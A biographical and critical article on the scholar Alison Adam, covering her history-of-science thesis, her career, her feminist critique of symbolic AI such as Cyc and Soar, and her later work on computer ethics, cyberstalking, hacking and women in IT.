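# Alison Adam: a career in computing, gender, ethics and the history of forensic science

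## Education, work in industry and university posts

Alison Adam is a British scholar of science and technology and Professor Emeritus of Science, Technology and Society at Sheffield Hallam University. By her own account in the university's *Professor Emeritus Alison Adam*, she researched gender and artificial intelligence before moving into computer ethics, and has spent the last ten or so years on the history of forensic science, mostly in Britain. Readers of AI ethics tend to know her for the earlier work, especially *Artificial Knowing* (1998), her book on gender and AI. The University of Cambridge's *Works Cited*, the bibliography of a project on the history of AI, includes both that book and her 1995 article "Embodying Knowledge: A Feminist Critique of Artificial Intelligence".

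She has held chairs in science and technology studies (STS) and in information systems. STS is the study of how societies and the science and technology they produce shape each other. Information systems is the study of how organisations and people build and use computer systems. The two fields overlap considerably. For example, when a hospital installs a new system for patient records, a researcher in information systems would typically ask whether the design fits the work on the wards and why some nurses still keep paper notes. An STS researcher might start with the list of diagnoses that staff can enter, asking who drew it up and what happens to a patient whose complaint is not on it.

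### The 1988 thesis

Adam earned her doctorate at Sheffield City Polytechnic, which became Sheffield Hallam University in 1992. So far as the record shows, the doctorate was unrelated to computing. In *Spontaneous generation in the 1870s*, Adam (1988) examined a British dispute over whether microorganisms could arise from non-living matter, and tried to explain why some of Britain's best-known scientists opposed the idea so strongly.

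In the basic experiment, an investigator boiled an infusion of, say, hay or turnip to kill whatever lived in it, sealed the flask and waited. If microbes appeared, either life had arisen afresh or a germ had survived the boiling or got in afterwards, and the experiment alone could not show which. Crellin, in *The Problem of Heat Resistance of Micro-organisms in the British Spontaneous Generation Controversies*, credits Louis Pasteur with largely disproving spontaneous generation in France around 1860, against spirited opposition from Félix Pouchet. In Britain the arguments went on for years. Certain infusions were still hard to sterilise, and the physicist John Tyndall's 1877 work on resistant germs did much to explain why. Once it was clear that some germs could survive boiling, growth in a boiled flask was poor evidence of spontaneous generation.

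The result mattered to medicine. The germ theory held that existing microorganisms cause fermentation, putrefaction and infectious disease, and Crellin points out that nobody could fully accept it while spontaneous generation still seemed possible. If microbes could form by themselves in diseased tissue, a doctor could not infer the source of an illness from finding them in a patient. Tyndall openly linked his opposition to spontaneous generation with his support for the germ theory, and Adam argues that he used the germ theory to promote a scientific approach to medicine.

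Tyndall was Professor of Natural Philosophy (roughly, physics) at the Royal Institution in London and a leading member of the group historians call the Victorian scientific naturalists, who wanted to explain the world by natural causes alone. His hostility to spontaneous generation looks odd at first, since the doctrine gives life a natural origin. According to *James E Strick, Sparks of life*, a review of the historian James Strick's later book on the debate, many people at first saw spontaneous generation as a natural part of scientific naturalism, alongside evolution. Henry Charlton Bastian, the doctrine's main British defender in the 1870s, argued the same. Strick assumes that the experiments were not clear enough to decide the matter. In his account, Tyndall and his ally Thomas Henry Huxley came to see Bastian as a loose cannon and thought it best to keep his theory separate from the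 general case for evolution.

Bastian also had more scientific support than the outcome suggests. Some biologists then believed that bacteria change from one form into another, which allowed for the possibility that very simple cells arise from smaller living units. This belief also undercut germ theories such as Robert Koch's, in which each disease has its own fixed species of bacterium. The encyclopedia entry *Bastian, Henry Charlton* describes Tyndall as an early and zealous convert to an oversimplified germ theory who suggested that Bastian's technique must be sloppy and added gratuitous insults.

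Adam had addressed the question of motive twelve years before Strick's book came out. She argued that spontaneous generation threatened some of the basic tenets of naturalism, and she traced the threat through evolution, protoplasm (the substance that Victorian biologists took to be the physical basis of life) and naturalistic explanations of disease. She concluded that Tyndall's campaign for scientific medicine was part of a larger campaign by the naturalists to spread their world-view and gain cultural leadership. Tyndall wanted doctors to accept the germ theory. If Adam is right, he also wanted the wider public to accept that men like himself were the people to consult about such things. Her claim about the campaign's purpose does not affect whether he was right about germs.

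Much of the thesis concerns how others received Tyndall's idea. Adam describes how experimenters shifted from physical conditions towards a bacteriological approach. She examines why leading medical scientists in pathology each accepted or rejected the germ theory. She then works through handbooks of sanitation and hygiene from the 1870s to the 1890s, in which findings from the dispute appear only gradually. The handbooks seem a good choice of evidence because they show what people responsible for drains and water supplies could read, which may have differed from what audiences at the Royal Institution heard. She concludes that the debate bridged the medical knowledge of the 1860s and the new bacteriology of the 1880s.

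The Alison Adam who wrote the thesis is very probably the same person, though the evidence is circumstantial. Neither her Sheffield Hallam profile nor the short author notes that accompany her books mention the doctorate. The attribution rests on the name, the institution (the polytechnic is the forerunner of the university where she later took a chair) and how well the subject fits her later work. Two years after the thesis, Adam (1990), in *What Can the History of AI Learn from the History of Science*, took up a question that a historian of science new to AI might well ask. That article is signed Alison E. Adam, and the same middle initial appears beside her Sheffield Hallam title in a journal's list of editors, the Open University's *Prof Alison E Adam*. This links the professor to the 1990 article but not quite to the thesis, because the 1988 catalogue entry has no middle initial.

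According to an undated author note on a bookseller's site, Alibris' *Alison Adam*, she has done research in STS "over a period of nearly forty years". The note describes her as a professor at Sheffield Hallam, a post she took up in 2012. If it was written in the 2010s, her research began between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, well before her first papers in computing. She was evidently doing research of this kind in the 1980s, and a doctorate in the history of science would account for it.

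### From industry to a chair

| Period | Where | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Before her academic career | Software industry | Technical consultant and systems analyst |
| Dates unknown | Lancaster University | Research fellow |
| Until 2000 | University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST) | Lecturer, then senior lecturer, in the Department of Computation |
| 2000–2003 | University of Salford | Rank unknown |
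| 2003–2008 | University of Salford | Professor of Information Systems |
| 2008–2012 | University of Salford | Professor of Science, Technology and Society |
| From 2012 | Sheffield Hallam University | Professor of Science, Technology and Society, later emeritus |

A systems analyst works out what an organisation needs from a computer system and writes a specification for programmers to build from. The two job titles come from the publisher's note to Adam's *Artificial Knowing*. According to Alibris, she spent "a number of years" in industry before she became an academic, so she had worked in commercial computing before she began to publish criticism of it.

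She had also written technical AI papers. An index of computing publications lists 36 papers by her from 1990 to 2012, under the name *Alison E. Adam*. The earliest, all from 1990, are the article on the history of science and two contributions to the volume *Women into Computing*. One of these is about women's careers in AI, and the other is about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists to give advice in a narrow field. Her 1992 paper at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence was on a model of reasoning by analogy, and a 1994 workshop paper was on retrieving legal cases by the similarity of their structure. Judging by their titles, both are ordinary AI research, and she published them in the same years as her first papers on gender and knowledge.

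The publisher's note to *Artificial Knowing* describes Adam as a lecturer at UMIST. If the note dates from the book's publication in 1998, she was promoted to senior lecturer within the two years before she left. The department had few senior women. Linda Macaulay became its first female professor in 1999, according to Archives of IT, an oral history collection. UMIST merged into the University of Manchester in 2004.

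She became Professor of Information Systems at Salford in 2003, and from 2004 to 2006 she was also Head of School at the university's Information Systems Institute. During that time she took part in WINIT and WINWIT, two projects on women in the IT industry with funding from the European Social Fund. She later directed Salford's Information Systems, Organisations and Society Research Centre.

Adam's chair at Salford changed in 2008 to Science, Technology and Society (STS), four years before she left for Sheffield Hallam. Judging by her title, then, the move did not cause her change of field. Of her 36 papers in the index, 23 date from 2000 to 2008, including seven from 2001, and only three from the following four years. Part of this drop may be due to the index, which covers computing journals and conferences and would miss most work in history. Running a research centre may also have left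 her less time to publish. But the timing fits her own account of when she turned to forensic science.

The new title does not by itself show a change in her research. According to Alibris' note, all her research falls within STS, including her work while she held a chair in information systems, and much of what she published in that chair was about gender and ethics in computing. Her later turn towards history is clearer. In *Crime, policing, technology and the development of forensic science*, Adam (2018) drew lessons for present-day policing from the 1930s, and the note beside her post described a shift of interest from information systems, gender and technology towards historical topics.

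At Sheffield Hallam University she belonged to the Cultural, Communication and Computing Research Institute. Between 2012 and 2014 she worked outside her usual subjects on *Make, Do and Mend*, the university's study of clothing repair, led by the fashion designer Alison Gwilt. The team surveyed attitudes to mending and ran workshops where they watched and recorded different ways of repairing a garment. Its members came from sociology, design, materials science and the study of well-being.

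### RAE 2008 and REF 2014

Adam also served on two of the national panels that judge research in British universities. Public funding bodies ran the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) in 2008 and replaced it with the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which reported in 2014. In both, departments submitted selected work for specialist sub-panels to grade, and the grades helped decide how much public research money each university received. The REF also graded the effects of research outside universities.

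In the 2008 research assessment she sat on the sub-panel for library and information management. For 2014 she was deputy chair of a larger sub-panel, which also covered communication, cultural and media studies. Computer science had its own panel in both exercises but STS did not, so people in her position had to fit in under another subject. The appointments suggest that the funding bodies trusted her judgement across a fairly wide range of the humanities and social sciences. They are also among the few parts of her career with firm dates.

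### Gaps in the record

The years before 2000 are the thinnest part of the biography. Several points remain open:

- **First degree.** Neither her university profile nor her author notes give a subject, a university or a year.
- **Industry.** Her employers and dates are unknown. So is the order of things: she may have studied for the doctorate before, during or after her time as an analyst.
- **Lancaster.** The fellowship has no dates, and its subject is unknown. It could have been a post in AI, in the history of science or in something else again.
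- **UMIST.** Her starting date is missing. The papers of the early 1990s don't help, because the index attaches a single affiliation, Salford, to her whole output.
- **Retirement.** She was still Professor in January 2018 and became emeritus at some point after that. In her profile she says she is continuing to research forensic science in the twentieth century, now with a focus on Scotland.

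## Gender and knowledge in artificial intelligence

During Adam's years in UMIST's Department of Computation, the dominant kind of artificial intelligence was still symbolic AI, which runs on explicit facts and rules written by people. To build a medical expert system, for example, a programmer interviews a specialist and turns the answers into a long list of if–then rules, which the program applies to reach its advice. Adam knew the technology first-hand. In 1994 she and three colleagues published a review of expert systems for chromatography, a laboratory method for separating mixtures. Adam (1995) cited that review in *A Feminist Critique of Artificial Intelligence*, alongside a programming textbook and a good deal of feminist philosophy.

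The philosophy came from feminist epistemology, the study of how gender affects what counts as knowledge and whom people accept as a knower. Adam had already applied it to AI in "Gendered Knowledge", a 1993 article, and in a 1994 paper for a conference on women, work and computerisation whose proceedings she co-edited. Another article from 1995, "Artificial Intelligence and Women's Knowledge", contains the earliest use of the term "feminist AI" that Toupin (2025), in *Feminist Yapay Zekâyı Şekillendirmek*, could find. (This is the Turkish translation of Sophie Toupin's 2023 history of the subject.)

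Philosophical critics of AI such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle had argued for years about whether a computer could be intelligent at all. Adam and Furnival (1995), in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, pointed out that these critiques left out race, class and gender, and so did not address whether AI systems might reinforce existing power structures. Adam and Furnival preferred to judge a system by whether people could accept it and use it in their working lives.

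### AI as engineering

Adam opens *Artificial Knowing* by asking what sort of thing AI is. A 1985 survey had found researchers torn between treating it as a science of intelligence and as a technology. She classes it as engineering because people in AI design and build things. She says critics who see AI as an attempt to create an artificial mind are "looking at things on the wrong level".

The rest of Adam's argument depends on treating AI as engineering. The main question about a theory of the mind is whether it is true, but engineering involves design decisions, so it is fair to ask who made them and what they took for granted. A philosopher might ask whether a program that gives tax advice understands tax law. Someone following Adam's approach would ask who wrote its rules, and whether they had in mind a salaried manager or a cleaner with three part-time jobs.

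Adam also thinks the culture of engineering explains why builders rarely discuss such things. It lets them get on with the design and set aside difficult questions about intelligence. As a former systems analyst, she has some sympathy with this, and she accepts that too much philosophy could stop anyone from producing a working system.

### Cyc and the missing knower

Her main example is Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Expert systems were brittle, failing completely outside their narrow fields because they lacked knowledge that everybody has. Adam and Furnival mention medical systems that asked male patients whether they were pregnant. To remedy this, Lenat had staff enter a vast number of everyday facts, for instance that if you are in Manchester, your left foot is in Manchester too. He hoped that by 1999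 nobody would think of buying a computer without Cyc on it. Cyc was not ready for commercial use until 2016, according to *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022), a reassessment of Adam's book.

Philosophers often express knowledge as "S knows that p", where S is a person and p is a statement. *The Knowing Subject in AI* (1998), the third chapter of Adam's book, is about S. The philosopher Lorraine Code had objected that this formula assumes it doesn't matter who S is. Adam argues that symbolic AI inherited this assumption. Designers think of an expert system as holding what anyone with the training would know, so they see no need to record whose knowledge it is.

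The knower in Cyc is hard to find, and Adam looked for it in how the system's builders handled disagreement. They tagged some entries as "beliefs", which in practice meant minority opinions. Entries without the tag counted as knowledge and belonged to what the team called TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe. Adam took the name literally and described that world as one of middle-class, male, professional knowledge.

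One of the untagged entries was that American drivers are unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. Keyes and Creel report Adam's objection that the odds may depend on the driver's gender, age and race, and on the type of car. A driver whom the police stop every other week might well dispute the entry, but that view could appear in Cyc only as a belief.

Adam found a related problem in Soar, a problem-solving program by the AI pioneer Allen Newell. Its methods came from studies of how young male students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology tackled puzzles in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Newell and his colleagues treated the results as a general account of human problem-solving. The students also had to work alone. Adam draws on Code and the philosopher Annette Baier to argue that this leaves out much of how people come to know things, since we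 learn from others as children and still rely on them as adults.

### Know-how and the laser study

The next chapter is about the p, the thing known. Here Adam relies on the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning skill or know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. Her best illustration is a study by the sociologist Harry Collins of physicists who were trying to build a new type of laser, the TEA-laser, in the 1970s. Although they had experience with lasers and had the published papers, they could not get one working until they had served a short apprenticeship at a laboratory that already had one. The scientists who knew how to build the laser could not have written down everything that mattered, because they were not aware of all that they knew.

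This is a problem for symbolic AI, in which all knowledge must be entered as statements. A programmer cannot enter what a physicist knows how to do but cannot put into words. Collins later used the same idea to argue that expert systems could never take in all human knowledge. Adam agrees that know-how may be impossible to capture completely in any language, natural or artificial, but insists there is nothing mystical about it. People pass it on all the time through teaching and practice.

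Adam and Furnival address gender by asking whose skills are left out. They discuss the sociologist Hilary Rose, who wanted to base a new theory of knowledge on women's work caring for children and adults. Rose argued that traditional epistemology makes this work invisible by putting the mind above the body. Adam and Furnival accept her point about invisibility but doubt that oppression gives women a more accurate view of the world.

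### The sex discrimination law system

Alongside her critical work, Adam wrote a 1995 paper with Chloe Furnival, her former master's student, describing a prototype expert system for people who suspected they had suffered sex discrimination. In Britain, these people could go to a trade union, an overworked Citizens Advice Bureau or the Equal Opportunities Commission, which had only four regional offices. Adam and Furnival wanted to put the system in public libraries, advice bureaux and job centres.

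Under the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975, a woman bringing a claim had to show that she had been treated worse than a man would have been in the same circumstances. Feminist legal theorists objected that this made men's lives the standard and left her to prove her case. Adam and Furnival add that many women had little confidence in their own complaints. A woman might feel strongly that something was wrong at work and still think her evidence "too subjective" to mention.

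Adam and Furnival saw the system partly as a translator. The user would describe her situation in a dialogue with the program, which would gather the features of her case, look for matching past cases and suggest what to do next. An earlier project, the Forms Helper, had similarly turned social security claimants' own accounts of their circumstances into the department's language. Adam and Furnival hoped that this help might also change how users saw events, for example by showing them that what a manager called harmless flirtation could have a legal name.

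The influence of feminist theory is clearest in the limits placed on the system. Keyes and Creel note that legal expert systems of the time usually assessed whether a case would succeed, whereas this one would show the user similar cases and let her judge whether to go on. The designers did not want to raise false hopes, since the courts would decide the case in the usual way however feminist the software was. They also took seriously Collins's argument that a user needs some of the expert's background to make sense of an expert system. They decided that the program should at some point send a lay user to a human adviser, rather than keep adding knowledge to it in the hope of closing the gap.

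Furnival built the prototype in PROLOG, a programming language based on logic, for her 1993 master's dissertation. Time and money ran out before anyone could test it on a wider population, so there is no evidence on whether it gave users confidence or helped them bring better cases.

It is also hard to say how much of the design came from the theory. The idea of translating the user's account into official language owed a good deal to the Forms Helper, and a designer with no interest in feminism could also have chosen to show users similar past cases. In the joint paper, published two years after the dissertation, the pair decline to make "too grand a claim" that they had built the system on feminist principles, and present it as a beginning. The theory probably did influence the decision not to have the system give a verdict, which follows naturally from their view of the user as someone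 who knows things, although a designer could have reached the same decision for other reasons.

A second student, Maureen Scott, worked on a system to repair misunderstandings in conversation between women and men. According to Toupin, Scott started from the premise that women do most of this repair work, treated them as the experts, and used interviews with feminists as the system's source of knowledge. Adam admitted that the system's model of speech was white, middle-class and Anglo-American, and probably did not even fit New York Jewish speech. Like Furnival's prototype, the system went no further than a student project, and funders were not interested.

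Adam acknowledged the contradictions in such systems. In a passage quoted in Pinto's *Adam’s view on AI and its specific problems*, she concedes that they are "just as disembodied and unsituated" as conventional ones, but she still thought them worth building. The poet Audre Lorde had warned that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house. *Shaping Feminist Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Toupin, 2022) quotes Adam's more modest hope to "make a few scratches in the masonry". She also saw limits to what feminists would design. When a man at a workshop asked her how a fighter plane would look if a feminist designed it, she replied that feminists don't design fighter planes.

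### Gender bias or a limit of formal rules?

The argument from know-how does not by itself show a gender bias. Collins's subjects were laser physicists, who have plenty of scientific authority, and a symbolic system could not have captured their skill either. Dreyfus had made a similar case about bodies and rules without bringing in women. To reach a conclusion about gender, Adam needs a further premise: either women do more of the work that depends on unstated skill, or people take such skill less seriously when women have it. Both are plausible, and Rose's account of caring work supports them. But they are claims about how a society divides and values work, and formal rules would fail to capture a nurse's skill whether the nurse was a man or a woman.

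Cyc's hidden knower supports Adam's argument better because, as Keyes and Creel explain, Cyc's formal machinery could hold competing models of the world. Cyc's builders reserved this option for scientific theories that they considered of similar standing, or for older ones still useful in teaching, such as Newtonian physics. They could have extended it to other disagreements. As Adam says, they were using their own judgement about whose views deserved equal treatment when they tagged a minority view as a mere belief.

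It is less clear whether the result was specifically a gender bias. Most of the evidence is about who the builders were, and their class, race, nationality or profession could explain the gaps equally well. Adam and Furnival ask whether women, children and ethnic minorities might become groups whose beliefs Cyc marked as suspect. They cite no entry that disparages women, and they accept that someone could design Cyc to expose unfairness. Adam says in the book that her example systems were still some way from public use. Her concern was the picture of knowledge they conveyed, so the lack of documented harm does not count against her, but it limits what the examples can prove.

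The evidence from Soar has a similar limit. A sample of young men at one American college is a poor basis for claims about everybody. To show that it mattered that they were men, one would need evidence that women solve the same puzzles differently.

Adam's examples are also in some tension with her philosophy. Adam and Furnival distinguish three kinds of feminist epistemology. Feminist empiricists think that scientists can remove sexism by following their own methods more strictly. Standpoint theorists hold that oppressed groups can see some things more truly than their oppressors. Feminist postmodernists reject the idea of a single truth and stress that every observer sees from a particular position. Adam and Furnival lean towards postmodernism, though they worry that it could slide into "anything goes", and they dismiss empiricism as not radical enough. Yet an empiricist could make the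 same complaint about Soar's sample, and could call Cyc's entry on speeding incomplete if the police ticket some groups more readily than others.

The publisher of Adam's book quotes a reviewer in *Work, Employment & Society*, who wrote that earlier critics had noticed AI's asocial view of intelligence but had not connected it with gender relations. This is a fair description of what she added. Reviewers' criticisms are harder to establish than their praise, because publishers choose quotations to sell books and no reply by Adam to a critical review has been found. She returned to the theme in *Deleting the Subject* (2000), an article in the journal *Minds and Machines*.

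### From hand-written rules to machine learning

Most AI now learns by finding statistical patterns in a large collection of examples, instead of relying on facts typed in one by one. This considerably weakens the argument from know-how, because a learning system needs only examples of a skill, whereas symbolic AI needed someone to put the skill into words. Today's systems write fluent prose and recognise faces, although nobody could state the rules for either.

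A narrower version of the argument still holds. A system cannot learn from examples that nobody recorded, and people record some kinds of work far more than others. There are millions of encyclopedia articles and holiday photographs online, but much less material on how an experienced carer calms a confused patient. Keyes and Creel make the related point that systems trained on sources such as Wikipedia and the photo site Flickr tend to reflect the people and knowledge already recognised there.

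They think Adam's question about whose knowledge a system represents carries over best. Cyc's tags are gone, but someone still chooses a system's data and goals. They cite Safiya Noble's 2018 book on search engines, in which image searches for "business attire" returned only white men in suits. Search results change, so this example is weak evidence about any particular system in use now, but it shows how a default viewpoint can arise without an engineer entering it as a fact.

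Keyes and Creel do not think personalised results solve this, because each user gets something closer to her own view but still sees nothing of anyone else's. They prefer a method by the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame that deliberately mixes sources. In their worked example, a search for papers on climate change first gives nine results from North America and Western Europe and one from Latin America. After mixing, the top ten has two from each of five regions.

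They are also wary of simply collecting more data from people whom AI has neglected. Technology companies responded to complaints about bias in facial recognition by collecting images of more diverse faces, which brought more people into surveillance systems. Rebuilding Scott's conversation project with ordinary machine learning would raise the same problem, because someone would have to gather a huge amount of women's speech in one place and would then control it.

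Keyes and Creel suggest federated learning. For example, a phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's messages and sends back only the changes to the model, so the messages never leave the phone. In the multitask version, participants can also propose what the model should learn, rather than leaving the company at the centre to set the goal. Keyes and Creel call this a partial solution and admit that it does not change whose knowledge society values. Like Adam, they want feminists to build systems as well as criticise them, but they have not built the one they propose.

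Recent writers have used Adam's work more than they have reassessed it. Toupin argues that most of Adam's questions are still relevant and that many current feminist AI projects name Adam as an inspiration, though she finds these projects as small and full of contradictions as the two student prototypes. 4S, the international society for STS, has published a call for a conference panel that draws on Adam's 1995 critique to ask how feminist research might inform the study of AI systems in use today. *Abstracted Away* (2026), a paper on AI research communities, cites both "Gendered Knowledge" and "Deleting the Subject".

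None of these works quotes Adam on current AI, and no public comment by her on the subject has been found. Keyes and Creel thank her in their acknowledgements but do not say what she thought of their proposals.

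## Feminist ethics, computing and online privacy

In her work on AI, Adam asked whose knowledge a computer system represents. By 2001 she was asking a similar question about computer ethics, the study of moral issues raised by computing, such as privacy, hacking and responsibility for what systems do. Writers in that field often describe how a good professional or citizen would act, and she wanted to know what sort of person they had in mind.

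Adam drew on feminist ethics, moral theory that considers gender, power and relations of care, and questions the ideal of the detached individual judge. Much of it builds on the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who argued in her 1982 book *In a Different Voice* that the standard scale of moral development ranked reasoning from rules and rights above reasoning about care for particular people. Adam's 2001 article "Computer Ethics in a Different Voice" echoes the title of Gilligan's book.

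Suppose a manager wants to read an employee's emails. Someone who reasons from rights would ask whether the employee has a right to privacy and whether company policy overrides it. Someone working from feminist ethics would also ask what the employee stands to lose by objecting, and how the two of them will work together afterwards.

### The 2005 book

In *Gender, ethics and information technology*, Adam (2005) discusses hacking, privacy, surveillance, cyberstalking and Internet dating. She claims that nobody can properly understand these issues without seeing them as gender problems.

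Adam objects to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt, and to a liberalism that treats people online as free and equal individuals who can look after themselves. She calls the result a "free market" approach to ethics, with a shallow view of equality. For example, a forum may let everybody post on the same terms, but women still have less say if threats drive them away.

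Liberal politics separates the public world of work and government from the private world of home and family, where the state is reluctant to step in. Feminists have long complained that this left women unprotected from abuse at home. Adam argues that the usual responses to problems on the Internet repeat this split.

She and a Salford colleague, Frances Bell, had already looked at the moral theory behind computer ethics. *Whatever Happened to Information Systems Ethics?* describes that theory's typical decision-maker as a rational individual who picks the right principle and acts on it, free of ties to other people. A junior programmer who thinks a product is unsafe may know which principle applies and still be unable to stop the release. Bell and Adam add that professional codes focus on professionals at the expense of users and other workers, and that few people in computing need a licence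 to practise anyway.

They recommend bringing an ethics of care into the teaching of systems analysis rather than leaving ethics to a separate module. In their own module at Salford, a small group of students, mostly from computer science and software engineering, never saw the point of the subject.

David Sanford Horner's review in *Information, Communication & Society*, quoted on the publisher's page for Adam's book, said the book deserved "a much wider audience". Its central claim is probably too strong, though. Gender could be essential to understanding cyberstalking but matter much less to, say, whether a government may store everyone's phone records.

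### Objections to questionnaire studies

Much research on ethics in computing and business relies on questionnaires. Researchers briefly describe a situation, such as an employee copying the firm's software to use at home, ask people what they would do, and analyse the answers statistically. Some researchers look for differences between men and women.

Bell and Adam object that this method assumes there is a right answer and that a short description is enough to reveal it. They also think it reduces moral behaviour to the final decision and ignores the process and circumstances that led to it. Their third objection is that much of moral life involves no decision. For example, a colleague who is patient with a struggling trainee may never have decided to be patient. In addition, nobody knows how well people's answers match what they do.

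With two colleagues, Adam searched ten information systems journals from 1992 to 2002 and found only 15 papers and one special issue on gender. Nine of the papers were quantitative. According to *The Women in IT (WINIT) Final Report* (Griffiths and Moore, 2006), Adam and her colleagues criticised much of this work as essentialist because it treated men and women as opposite types and measured the gap between them. Such a comparison can easily mislead if, for instance, the women in a sample answer cautiously because they hold more junior posts than the men.

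Better questionnaires could address some of these criticisms. A researcher can compare women and men of the same rank, or ask how people reached a decision. Interviews, which Adam preferred, also record what people say rather than what they do. Bell and Adam themselves cite a statistical survey when it supports their argument that ethics courses may not work. The survey found no significant difference in ethical values between business students who had taken such a course and those who had not.

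### Cyberstalking

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cyberstalking* takes a conventional approach that starts from the law. It likens cyberstalking to ordinary stalking, because both involve persistent behaviour that causes apprehension and fear, and considers how far traditional legislation can deal with it.

Adam thought that such accounts left out gender. She made the case in "Cyberstalking and Internet pornography: Gender and the Gaze" (2002) and again in a chapter with the same subtitle in the 2005 book. In feminist film theory, the gaze is a way of looking that gives the watcher power over the person watched. The concept fits stalking well, since the stalker may know a lot about the victim while she doesn't know who he is.

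In *Internet Dating, Cyberstalking and Internet Pornography*, Adam (2005) also objects to the idea that people leave their bodies behind when they go online. She says that Western philosophy has traditionally associated the body with women, and that the most extreme cyberculture enthusiasts dismiss the body as mere "meat". That view can make an online threat seem less than real, even though a woman who receives a message describing the coat she wore that morning has good reason to be afraid on her way home.

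The evidence partly supports this. In the book, Adam assumes that most cyberstalkers are men and most victims women. *Cyberstalking*, a master's thesis at the University of Bedfordshire, notes that earlier research found more male victims than expected, and that female victims mainly fear physical harm while male victims mainly fear for their reputation. Women may therefore make up a smaller share of victims than Adam assumed, but her more important point, that gender affects the kind of harm victims experience, is fairly well supported. Her 2002 article used individual cases, which can show how stalking affects someone but not how common a pattern is.

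### Hacking

The best-known version of hackers' own "hacker ethic" comes from the journalist Steven Levy's 1984 book *Hackers*. It holds that information should be free and that people should judge hackers by their hacking, not by degrees, age, race or position, a list that omits gender. Adam's "Hacking into Hacking" (2003) was about gender and the hacker phenomenon, and in the 2005 book she asked why most hackers are men. She called the hacker ethic "masculine" and "libertarian", and complained that it put freedom of speech above the rights of vulnerable people.

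The shortage of women among hackers does not by itself show that the hacker ethic is masculine. Men also held most jobs in computing, so most hackers might have been men whatever they believed. Adam's case is stronger on what the ethic fails to deal with, because judging people only by their skill does not help a woman whom other hackers drive away before she has shown any.

Accounts also differ on where the libertarianism came from. *Maestros or Misogynists*, a book chapter on gender and hacking, argues that "technolibertarian" groups and the computer underground undermined hacking's early values. Its author hoped those values would revive through hacktivism, the use of hacking techniques for political protest, in which more women were taking part. If this is right, Adam was describing what hacking had become, and hacking could change again.

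Something like that has since happened, at least on a small scale. *Feminist Hackerspaces* describes spaces that feminist hackers have set up for themselves. It cites Adam's 2003 article, along with other studies of female hackers and their absence, as work that research should now move beyond. The feminist groups fit Adam's view that the culture was the obstacle, since women took up hacking on different terms once they had somewhere to do it.

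### Can a database be moral?

In *Delegating and Distributing Morality*, Adam (2006) asks whether people can hand over the moral task of protecting privacy to a computer database.

She begins with two British tragedies. Victoria Climbié died in 2000, aged eight, after terrible cruelty by the aunt she lived with. Up to 14 authorities had been involved, and one problem was that they did not share what they knew. In 2002 Ian Huntley, a school caretaker, murdered two ten-year-old girls in Soham. He had been the subject of complaints of rape, indecent assault and underage sex between 1995 and 1999. Humberside Police had erased the files because they believed data protection law required it, so the checks before his appointment missed the complaints. But the law allowed exceptions where a crime might be involved.

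The government responded with plans for a national database of all 11 million or so children. Adam did not reject the idea, but she doubted that it could make up for overstretched and poorly trained staff, and she worried about false accusations against parents. She also pointed out that the database would not have prevented the Soham murders, because the missing records in that case were about the killer. She was more critical of a roboticist's suggestion that parents could track their children with implanted microchips, which she thought would hand far too much of the duty of care to a device.

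Adam compares three approaches to what people can delegate to machines. One comes from Harry Collins, whose laser study she had used in her work on AI, and the philosopher Martin Kusch. They held that machines can take over only actions that someone could copy without understanding them. Dialling a number might qualify, but writing a love letter would not, because the right words depend on the situation. They treated moral responsibility as a separate matter.

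The philosopher Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that software or an organisation can do good or evil if it interacts with its surroundings, has some autonomy and can adapt. In their view, it need not have intentions or be responsible for what it does.

The third approach is actor-network theory, which treats action as the product of people and things working together. Bruno Latour's example is a car that flashes and beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt. The engineers wanted drivers to behave safely and built that wish into the car. Madeleine Akrich describes how, in Ivory Coast, the electricity bill became a way to collect local taxes.

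Adam sides mostly with Latour and Akrich. Like Floridi and Sanders, she thinks something can play a part in moral action without having intentions, and she does not argue that a machine can carry moral responsibility. She disagrees with them, however, about what can play such a part. A database of personal records has little autonomy and would probably fail Floridi and Sanders's test, but Adam thinks this does not matter, because morality belongs to the whole network: the designers, the people who decide when to release a record, and the database that holds it.

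This is useful for thinking about design but less useful for deciding who is to blame. A police system could, for example, refuse to delete a complaint involving a child until a named officer had given a reason. But in the Humberside case, people misread the law and erased the files, and calling the database part of a moral network does not clarify who should answer for that. Adam asks for a balance between people and machines but gives no test for when a system has it.

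Two years later she defended a more ambitious theory of Floridi's, information ethics. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, explains that the theory counts anything, from a person to a computer file, as an information object, and holds that every such object is valuable in itself and so deserves moral respect. Critics disliked that the theory no longer put humans first. Adam (2008), in *Ethics for things*, defends the theory using actor-network theory, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's idea of objects as "moral mediators", and Daniel Dennett's view that we can treat a thing as if it had intentions without settling whether it does.

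These sources seem to suit her earlier argument better than this one. They help explain how an object can influence what people do, but Floridi also needs to show that people owe the object something. A seat belt can make a driver behave well without the driver owing it respect. Brey instead proposes respecting many objects because of their value to people, which would cover most of the cases people worry about, including personal records.

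### Women in IT work

Adam's research on women in the IT industry belongs to critical information systems, a field that examines power and inequality as well as efficiency. If a call centre installs software that times its staff, for example, most researchers would want to know whether calls get shorter, but a critical researcher would also ask whether the staff had any say in the decision.

Adam and Helen Richardson directed Women in IT (WINIT), a two-year project at Salford that ended in 2006. Marie Griffiths and Karenza Moore did the research and wrote the final report. They ran an online survey of women working in IT in England and interviewed 19 women at length. In *Issues raised by the women in IT (WINIT) project in England*, Moore and Griffiths report that they had hoped for 750 survey responses and got 479.

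| Survey finding | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Work full-time | 86% |
| Have no children | 54% |
| Agree that the IT industry discriminates against women | 56% |
| Can imagine working in IT in the future | 82% |
| Would encourage young women to enter IT | 90% |
| Expect the industry to have a female-friendly image in future | 38% |

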